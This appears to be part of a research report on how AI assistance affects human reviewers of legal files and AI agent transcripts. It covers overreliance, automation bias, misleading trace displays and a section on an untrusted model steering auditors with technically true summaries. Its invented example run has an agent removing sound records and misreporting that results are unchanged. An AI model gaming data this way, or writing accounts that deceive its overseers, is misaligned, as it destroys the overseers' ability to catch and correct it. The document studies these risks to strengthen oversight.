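The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 debt collection requests of this kind each year. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 per cent should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32 per cent had errors the creditor should have corrected first.

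The assistant works through a case file of about 55 pages, one requirement at a time. It retrieves the pages that look relevant, and GPT-4.1 picks out quotes and tables from them. A program then searches for each quote in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model uses what remains to write a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") and an explanation that cites the quotes. The reviewer can open the cited page with the passage highlighted.

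In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, spending at most 10 minutes per case. They were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Both groups had the case files and the same checklist, in which Worledge and colleagues combined the detailed checks into seven requirements. The correct answers came from majority votes among other law students, who had spent an average of 14 minutes per case.

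Students with the assistant spent an average of 12.8 seconds less on each requirement, a saving of 25.9 per cent. That implies about 49 seconds without the assistant and 37 with it, or 5.8 and 4.3 minutes for all seven requirements. Their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, a relative improvement of 6.0 per cent. The effect varied a good deal between requirements.

| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Time saved |
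|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 91% | 24% |

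For all four requirements with savings of 30 per cent or more, the reviewer has to search several pages for particular facts. Proof of agreement is usually in one place, so the assistant can save little searching. Checking the ownership record takes additional reasoning after the reviewer has found the documents. The savings on these two requirements weren't statistically significant. This pattern matches the ceiling formula's prediction that the assistant helps most where finding and reading make up most of the work. Speed-ups across the requirements range from 1.08 to 1.52.

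Accuracy is a poor substitute for the catch rate here, because most cases meet most requirements. Of the 204 reviews in each group, 32 involved a defect in the payment date or filing deadline. A student who accepted all 204 without reading them would have caught none of the defects but still been right 84 per cent of the time, more often than the unaided students were.

Worledge and colleagues also report catch rates, but on few defects. Unaided students caught defects that should have prevented judgment in 73 per cent of 11 reviews, and assisted students in 82 per cent, a difference of one review. With assistance, the catch rate for requests that exceeded the original claim rose from 61 to 94 per cent of 18 reviews, though they attribute this change to only one or two cases. For errors that the creditor could correct, the catch rate rose from 86 to 89 per cent of 44 reviews, while the false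 rejection rate fell from 31 to 18 per cent. The catch rate for a wrong address for the debtor fell from 68 to 63 per cent of 19 reviews.

These numbers are too small to show that the assistant raised the catch rate. But the catch rate for the 44 correctable errors would have had to fall from 86 to about 64 per cent to cancel the speed-up, and nothing in the results suggests a fall that large. The drop in false rejections would also save time after the review, and the 25.9 per cent figure doesn't include that time.

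### Did the law students rely on the assistant too much?

Worledge and colleagues looked for overreliance by counting the cases in which an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation and an unaided student got the same requirement right. They found only a few such cases per requirement, but the cases occurred across the requirements. The assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more by following correct recommendations where unaided students had erred than they lost by following wrong ones.

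Averaged over the seven requirements, the unaided students were right about 88 per cent of the time, the assistant alone about 93 per cent and the assisted students about 94 per cent. So a student who accepted every recommendation without checking it would have scored almost as well as the assisted students. Worledge and colleagues don't claim that the one-point difference between the assistant and the assisted students is statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the assistant improved the students' decisions, but much weaker evidence that the students improved on the assistant's. The assistant's mistakes were also accidental, so the trial can't show how the students would have done with an assistant that chose its quotes to mislead them.

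Several features of the trial may have affected the size of the gain. When a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which could have lowered the catch rate of the slower, unaided group. The time limit may also have shortened that group's longest reviews, in which case the true saving would be larger. The students were new to the task, and they used the assistant for only one session, which gave them little time to become complacent.

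The court also gives each case less time than the trial did. The sample included 92 cases chosen because the creditor had requested a default judgment. The court granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented it. The unaided students rejected most cases of this type, perhaps because they had up to 10 minutes and an explicit checklist. Worledge and colleagues expect that a shorter limit might increase the assistant's effect on accuracy and reduce its effect on time. That would suit a court, which has to rule on every request and so can't use saved time to cover more of them.

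### Highlights and summaries

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of AI assistance. In early 2022 they had 206 law students read three legal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answer questions about the facts and arguments. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary above the questions, some saw AI highlights in the text, some saw both, and some saw neither.

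Students without assistance took an average of 1,338 seconds to review the three documents. Those with highlights took 941 seconds, which is 29.7 per cent less time, or 1.42 times as fast. Summaries did not measurably change the time. Students with both were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlights alone, although the evidence for the second difference is weak.

Accuracy was nearly the same in all four groups, between 85.4 and 87.7 per cent. The statistical test could rule out only differences larger than about 7 percentage points, so highlights may have lowered accuracy slightly. But they would have had to lower it to about 61 per cent to cancel a 1.42-fold speed-up. Students with highlights explained their opinions at the same length as the other students and were as likely to read to the end of the document, so they don't seem to have saved time by being careless.

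It isn't clear why the highlights helped. The shading showed how much weight the model had given each word when it wrote the summary, and wasn't designed to guide readers. Nielsen and colleagues present circumstantial evidence that the students weren't simply finding the answers in the shaded text. The summaries may have failed because they were too short. One sentence saying that a company used misleading information to collect a debt won't tell a reader which state is in the company's address. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the page-long summaries that current models write for agent runs.

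The experiment used only good AI output. Nielsen and colleagues chose from documents whose summaries two attorneys had both rated fit to publish, and 58 of the 100 candidates qualified. The students never saw a misleading highlight, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have missed because of one. They also had the questions beside the text, while an auditor of the invented 180-step run would have no question about whether step 112 changed the results.

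### Measurements on agents' work

Two recent experiments timed people checking the work of AI agents. *HANSEL* (2026) presents a tool for checking answers that an agent has found on the web. A model selects the pages that led to the answer, and the tool reopens them as the agent left them, with the relevant passages highlighted. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four right and four wrong, alternating between the tool and an ordinary chat interface with source links. Both interfaces included a step-by-step record of the agent's actions.

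When participants ended up with the correct answer, they took an average of 130.4 seconds with the tool and 167.7 without it, a speed-up of 1.29. The saving was about the same across all trials. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 trials with the tool (67.9 per cent) and 17 of 28 without it (60.7 per cent). They probably caught errors more often than that, since a participant could notice that an answer was wrong and still fail to correct it. The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

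*HANSEL* also shows a limit to the time saved. In a separate test on 96 tasks, the tool reduced 497 visited pages to 227, or by 54 per cent, but in the experiment it reduced review time by only 22 per cent. In half of the correctly answered trials with the tool, participants also used an external browser, sometimes to double-check and sometimes because the embedded page was too small to read.

The tool is less suited to auditing an agent's conduct. Its model is instructed to leave out abandoned plans and keep only what led to the final answer. If an agent sent someone's personal data to a website and then tried a different approach, the evidence could omit the page where it sent the data.

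The largest speed-up comes from VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's recorded actions as a branching diagram (*From Watching to Steering*, 2026). Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, half with the diagram and half with the ordinary terminal log. With the diagram, they took 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7, making them 2.27 times as fast, and their accuracy rose from 76 to 95 per cent.

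Answering such questions is only part of an audit. The researchers chose the excerpt and wrote a question that told participants what to look for, and participants did not have to decide whether a run was acceptable. The diagram also marks failed actions in red, which helps reviewers find out why something broke. In the invented run, the script at step 112 worked, so the diagram would have shown it as another successful command.

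The table also includes an experiment by Norkute and colleagues (2021), described by Nielsen and colleagues, in which two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints with and without highlights.

| Study | Reviewers and task | Time without and with assistance | Speed-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students, legal requirements | About 49 s and 37 s per requirement | 1.35 | Up 5.3 points |
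| Nielsen and colleagues, highlights | Law students, questions on complaints | 1,338 s and 941 s for three documents | 1.42 | No measurable change |
| Nielsen and colleagues, summaries | Law students, same questions | No measurable difference | About 1 | No measurable change |
| *HANSEL* | 14 university participants, web agents' answers | 167.7 s and 130.4 s per answer | 1.29 | 75.0% and 82.1%, not significant |
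| *From Watching to Steering* | 20 users of coding agents, questions on excerpts | 99.7 s and 44.0 s per question | 2.27 | 76% and 95% |
| Norkute and colleagues | 2 legal employees, AI summaries | 148 s and 83 s per document | 1.78 | Not scored |

Excluding the summaries, people worked 1.29 to 1.42 times as fast in the experiments where they went through a whole case, document or answer and had their results scored. If that range carried over to agent transcripts, the team that can read 60 of its 200 runs in 40 hours could review 77 to 85. It would need a speed-up of 3.3 times to review all 200 at the same depth.

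### Professional reviewers and the cost of false alarms

None of these experiments timed professional reviewers on agent transcripts. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) did, but it had no unassisted group for comparison. After AI judges had checked each run step by step and flagged possible errors, three reviewers, each with more than ten years' experience in data science and language processing, decided whether each flag was right. They took about 20 minutes per run for customer service agents and about 30 for coding agents. The paper also cites an earlier estimate of about two hours to annotate a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

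Each run still took twenty or thirty minutes to review, even though a model had already marked the suspicious steps. The reviewers had to understand the run to decide whether a flag was justified, and they had about five flags per run to consider, from three versions of the AI judge. At those speeds, reviewing all 225 flagged runs once takes about 82 hours.

A quarter of the flags, 287 of 1,131, pointed to steps with no error. In another 289, the judge found the right step but explained the error badly, so a reviewer who trusted the explanation would have misunderstood the problem.

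The share of flags that were false alarms varied widely between judges. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, this false-alarm rate was 41 per cent with little reasoning and 16 per cent with lengthy reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 had the lowest rate, at 13 per cent, but it correctly located only 216 errors, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B with lengthy reasoning, so a team that chose its assistant only to reduce time wasted on false alarms would have picked the judge that missed more errors.

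The reviewers read only runs with at least one flag, because assessing the others would have meant doing the whole evaluation themselves. That was reasonable for a study of the judges' explanations, but in an audit, no person would see a bad run unless a model had flagged it.

### Where large multipliers come from

A team can easily get a multiplier much larger than 1.4 if the assistant decides which runs a person reads. Suppose the assistant flags 20 of the team's 200 runs and the reviewer reads only those, at 40 minutes each. The team could claim a tenfold speed-up because it processed 200 runs in 13 hours instead of 133.

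But reading only the flagged runs also lowers the catch rate. If the assistant flags 7 of the 10 bad runs and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the bad runs they read, the team catches 4.2 on average. Reading all 200 runs would have caught 6. The catch rate therefore falls from 60 to 42 per cent, and it is zero for the three bad runs the assistant didn't flag.

Flagging can still be an excellent use of the budget. Spending the same 13 hours on a random sample would cover 20 runs and catch 0.6 bad runs on average. Flagging catches seven times as many because 35 per cent of the runs the reviewer reads are bad, instead of 5 per cent. Each review takes as long as before. This is the case in which p doesn't cancel, and the result depends mainly on how many bad runs the assistant flags. The team could also spend its remaining 27 hours on a random 40 of the 180 unflagged runs, which would raise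 the expected total to about 4.6 catches and give the team some idea of what the assistant misses.

Other large figures measure something easier than catching bad runs. *HANSEL*'s participants were only 1.29 times as fast with a tool that removed 54 per cent of the pages, although a proportional saving would have made them more than twice as fast. Norkute and colleagues' reviewers were 1.78 times as fast with one kind of highlighting (a second kind saved no time), but they could submit only acceptable work, and nobody scored its quality. Their task was also to check an AI summary, so the highlighting cut the time they spent checking the model by 65 seconds per document.

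## Whether reviewers still judge for themselves

An assistant can lower the catch rate if reviewers accept its account instead of checking it. This can happen even when the assistant isn't deceptive, if it is right often enough that reviewers stop looking for its mistakes.

### Overreliance and justified reliance

Overreliance means accepting the assistant's account when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measured it as the share of an AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting a correct suggestion.

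Accepting an assistant's recommendations can be reasonable and still produce a high rate of overreliance. Suppose an assistant recommends a verdict on each of the team's 200 runs. It wrongly clears 4 of the 10 bad runs, wrongly flags 2 good ones and gets the other 194 right. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation is right 97 per cent of the time, probably more often than a tired person reading alone, but their overreliance rate is 100 per cent because they accept all 6 wrong recommendations. Relying on this assistant is justified if the team only wants as many correct verdicts as possible, but not if it wants the reviewer to find the 4 bad runs that the assistant cleared, because this reviewer will miss them all.

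Reviewers can't check everything either. Checking an account is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the account is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose 5 per cent of accounts are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and each missed error takes 10 hours to repair. A check then saves 15 minutes on average, so a 5-minute check is worth making and a 30-minute check isn't. The reviewer has to keep checking some accounts to know p at all. If an update makes the assistant worse, someone who has stopped checking won't notice.

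### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Researchers studied overreliance long before language models, particularly in aviation and healthcare. One cause is automation bias, which Mosier and colleagues define as using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information (cited in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring). This leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction or alert. In the invented run, a reviewer who overlooks step 112 because the assistant didn't highlight it makes an omission error, while one who approves the run because they read that the agent dropped 40 malformed records makes a commission error.

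Complacency means monitoring a system too little to catch its failures. According to research discussed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, it is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task manually. Reviewers may therefore become less likely to catch the assistant's remaining errors as it improves.

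*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence on both problems and explains them in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it, so a team can't assume that experienced reviewers are immune.

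The older systems mostly gave an alarm or a reading, but a language model also gives reasons. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent recommendation makes people less likely to work out another interpretation, and so more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically. That is plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens when reviewers read accounts of agents' work.

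Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. An anchored reviewer may read the whole transcript and still end up too close to the assistant's verdict. Telling reviewers to read more would therefore help with automation bias but not necessarily with anchoring.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies from Microsoft Research in 2026, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its ordinary trace lists the plan and each action, with screenshots and summaries of groups of actions.

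In the first study, participants used an agent to run three tasks at the same time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 at calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct saving.

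In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log's count of three items in the basket, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway. Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back if they didn't check something immediately.

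For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and asked 12 participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, whether finished answers were correct. Each participant saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

| Display | What it shows | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
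| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants did best with the specification, which contains the least information about the agent's process. But the tasks differed between displays, so those shown with the specification may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

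It isn't clear from the study which display would catch the most errors per hour in a sampled audit. Dividing the catch rates by the average times puts the citation display first. But most runs in a real audit are acceptable, and participants took longer to judge the right answer with the citation display (574 seconds) than with the specification (492) or the flowchart (320). Using those times instead puts the specification first and the citation display last, but each of those times comes from a single task.

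Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent had followed logical steps, "so I would believe it is correct". Others cited the supporting evidence on the screen, and some had missed information in screenshots they didn't open.

A flowchart of the invented run would look reasonable too: run the tests, find the failing records, clean the data, run the tests again, update the results. The error is in how the agent cleaned the data, and a box labelled "clean the data" wouldn't show that 34 of the 40 failing records were sound. The specification's list of assumptions could reveal the error if it included a claim the reviewer can test, such as "All 40 failing records are malformed".

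### Faster, and more confident when wrong

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that added a specification. This display marked each requirement with a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the record contradicted it. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked everything to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged two correct and two wrong answers with each display. They had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7.

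| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 1.2 points higher with the new display than with the ordinary trace. Dividing that difference by the typical spread of the ratings, about 1.3 points, and correcting for small samples gives a Hedges' g of 0.85. By convention, a g above 0.8 is a large effect. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 80 per cent of the mistaken approvals with the new display would have been made with more confidence than the average one with the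 ordinary trace.

The interval for the effect on confidence in wrong approvals runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. The comparison rests on 11 mistaken approvals with each display, and some people made more than one, so the evidence is weaker than ratings from 22 different people would be. The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the saving of 41 seconds may be chance. Averaged over all answers, the new display reduced the time from 233 to 221 seconds, a speed-up by a factor of only 1.05.

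Accuracy rose from 73 per cent with the ordinary trace to 77 per cent with the new display, but the published averages imply that participants caught no more of the wrong answers. They caught 13 of 24 (54 per cent) with either display. The whole rise came from participants wrongly rejecting two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

With the ordinary trace, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05). A team could therefore have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so confidence no longer helped to identify the approvals that needed another look. The numbers are small, but this may be the most worrying result in the study for an auditor.

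The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers suggest that seeing a row of them raised confidence, but they didn't test a version without check marks. They prepared the displays by hand and followed the agent's own record, so a requirement that was wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. In the invented run, a check mark beside "Reported results unchanged" could easily persuade a reviewer who never compared the two tables.

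Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. They redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could verify particular facts but couldn't tell whether the agent's search had been complete. A reviewer can check a lot this way and still miss the error, and the checking may make them more confident.

### When explanations help

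Earlier experiments had already found that explanations can make people accept an AI's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The study used examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Previous studies had mostly used an AI much better than the participants, which makes explanations look more useful than they are.

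An explanation can make people more accurate without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time in a task with two possible answers, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 points from accepting more right recommendations and falls by 0.1 × 5 points from accepting more wrong ones. The net gain is 4 points, but people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

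In the beer-review task, unaided participants were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. When the AI's answer also came with the words behind it highlighted, accuracy was 88 per cent. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. With book reviews, however, participants corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of those mistakes were obvious, which taught participants to be careful.

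Another approach was to show participants evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that a person who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that overreliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, much as in the inequality above. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

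The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze unaided took the most effort. They had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too.

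Further experiments supported the same account. Overreliance fell more when explanations were easier to check (a highlighted route is easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right"), and it fell when participants earned more for correct answers. After these results, the question became whether explanations make errors easier to find, rather than simply whether they help.

Summaries of agents' runs often fail that test. A wrong route through a maze crosses a wall somewhere, but a summary such as "cleaned the evaluation data" reads the same whether the agent removed 6 records or 40. The reviewer still has to open the script and look at the records, which is most of the work of reviewing step 112 without a summary. A check mark may even have the opposite effect to the highlighted route, because it makes the answer easier to accept but the requirement no easier to verify.

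Reviewers also have a different incentive from participants in the maze experiments, who could earn the reward for accuracy themselves. A bad approval often harms someone other than the reviewer, so a reviewer with a long queue may stop checking much sooner than is good for the organisation.

### What the meta-analyses measured

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

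The analysis found that people did better with AI than without it, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* misquotes the second result as showing that human-AI teams perform worse than either humans or AI alone. The original wording may have contributed to the mistake, because Vaccaro and colleagues write in their discussion that the teams did worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone".

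The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The analysis included a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. At classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90.

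On hotel reviews, participants scored 69 per cent because they overruled more correct suggestions than wrong ones. Accepting every suggestion would have given them the AI's own score of 73 per cent, so overreliance can't explain the loss. On birds, participants must have corrected the AI in at least 17 per cent of all cases to raise the score from 73 to 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

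For an audit, this implies that a reviewer adds most where they know something the assistant doesn't, such as the rules of the study in the invented run. Even if the assistant becomes more accurate, a team may still have reason to keep the reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the comparison with people alone still matters where full automation is unacceptable for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the audit is meant to have a person check on models, removing the person defeats its purpose, especially if the assistant might mislead deliberately.

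The analysis found no significant effect of explanations on either comparison. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone.

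That doesn't show that explanations now reduce overreliance. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation can produce the same improvement by making people accept more of its answers, right or wrong, as in the arithmetic above. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which would suit an audit in which the assistant finds the relevant steps and the person judges them. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

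### Two reviewers who start from the same draft

Some teams have two people review the same item so that one can catch what the other misses, but this works less well if both start from the same account of it. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had 18 volunteers divide videos into segments and label each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's draft. Three people labelled each video with the draft and three without.

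The draft cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, a 23 per cent reduction. It also slightly raised agreement between annotators, from 0.62 to 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Drawing boundaries in a video is partly arbitrary, so annotators who start from a draft may agree more because it removes differences that don't matter. They would also agree more if they all copied the same mistake. To distinguish the two, Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's labels with the consensus of all six annotators. The scores were almost equal, 0.64 with the draft and 0.63 without it, and they concluded that the draft hadn't distorted people's judgement.

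The comparison can't support that conclusion, because three of the six people who formed the consensus had seen the draft. If the draft had biased all three in the same direction, it would have biased the consensus too. A better test would compare both groups' labels with known answers or with labels from people who never saw the draft. When measured with an image model from the same family as the one that made the drafts, assisted labels also formed more coherent groups. That could mean the labels were less noisy, but it could also mean that annotators had moved towards the drafts. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that drafts can anchor annotators without their noticing.

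An audit can catch far fewer bad runs if its reviewers start to miss the same ones, even if each reviewer is as accurate as before. Suppose two people review the same 10 bad runs, each catches 60 per cent, and the team investigates a run if either of them rejects it. If their errors are independent, both miss a given run with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so together they catch 8.4 of the 10 on average. If they miss the same runs, they catch only 6.

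Now suppose both reviewers read the same summary, and it hides the fault so well in 3 of the 10 runs that neither catches those. Each must then catch 6 of the other 7 to keep the same individual catch rate. If their errors on those 7 are independent, the probability that both miss a given run is 1/7 × 1/7, so together they catch about 6.9 of the 10.

| | Independent errors | Shared summary hides 3 faults |
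|---|---|---|
| Caught by each reviewer | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Caught by at least one | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Runs on which they disagree | 4.8 | 1.7 |

The second reviewer adds 2.4 catches in the first case and only 0.9 in the second, for the same number of hours. Disagreements fall from 4.8 to 1.7, so the team has fewer signs that a run needs another look, though a manager could easily take the drop to mean that the reviews have become more consistent. The three hidden faults produce no disagreement because both reviewers approve those runs.

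High agreement between assisted reviewers, such as Zhao and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are right. Without known answers to check against, or reviewers who haven't seen the draft, a team can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the transcript and how much from the draft.

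## When the system that writes the explanation cannot be trusted

The reviewers in those experiments dealt with honest mistakes. A capable model could also steer reviewers, which means shaping an account so that they approve something they would reject if they knew the facts. It could do this without saying anything false. For the invented run, an assistant could write, "The agent found malformed records that made a test fail, removed them, and regenerated the results table from the cleaned data." Six of the records were malformed, and the sentence mentions the new table. A reviewer who reads only this sentence has little reason to open step 112.

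The argument that such reviews are worth little has three premises:

1. A hurried reviewer judges the account more than the record.
2. The account comes from a model that can make a bad action look acceptable, and nobody has shown that it won't.
3. The reviewer can't cheaply tell an honest account from a misleading one.

If all three hold, the reviewer's approval adds little to the model's own word. How little depends on how often the reviewer goes by the account alone. Suppose a reviewer who reads the record rejects 60 per cent of bad runs and 10 per cent of good ones, and the account makes every run look fine. If the reviewer goes by the account alone in a share w of reviews, then

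catch rate = (1 − w) × 60%

If w is two thirds, so that the reviewer reads the record only a third of the time, the catch rate falls to 20 per cent and the false rejection rate to 3.3 per cent. The approval ratio drops from 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25, to 0.967 / 0.80, or 1.21. If 5 per cent of all runs are bad, the share of approved runs that are bad rises from 2.3 per cent when the reviewer always reads the record to 4.2 per cent. If the reviewer never reads it, the ratio is 1 and approval is no evidence that a run is good.

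The model may well be honest, and if it is, its accounts are useful. But an approval that depends on the model being honest can't be used as evidence that it is honest.

### "The full record is one click away"

Most review tools let the reviewer open the transcript behind an explanation, so in principle reviewers can check the explanation instead of trusting it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people have both an explanation and the source material. Eighty online workers each judged 20 factual claims, half of them false. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool each other. One group saw only the claim, a second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw the claim with a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons, and a fourth saw the claim with both the passages and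 the paragraph. A fifth group saw the claim with two paragraphs, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false.

ChatGPT's single verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims. The table splits each group's accuracy by whether that verdict was right, including for the groups that didn't see it.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
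|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Participants with only the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim and those with only the passages took 2.53, so the explanation made them 2.5 times as fast. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had tossed a coin. Participants who had both took about 2.7 minutes, so they evidently read the passages, yet on claims with wrong explanations they were right less often than those who had only the passages (43 against 54 per cent). With 16 people in each group and few wrong explanations, that gap may be chance. It is clearer that adding the explanation to the passages saved no time. A reviewer can avoid relying on the account alone only by opening the record, which takes the time the account was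 meant to save.

A reviewer who opens the transcript is still reading the agent's version of events, because the agent wrote much of the transcript, including the note about malformed records at step 114.

The trial by Worledge and colleagues is evidence against the premise, because the law students in it corrected most of their assistant's mistakes while still working faster. But they had a fixed checklist. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for has a harder job, so the premise is more plausible for audits of agent runs than for a well-organised legal review.

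### What persuasive models can do

Models could write convincing false explanations several generations ago. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). They had 1,192 people rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, and others also saw a reason for it.

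A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. However, the researchers had picked the best of GPT-3's explanations. Participants also had nothing else to consult, so following the AI was partly reasonable.

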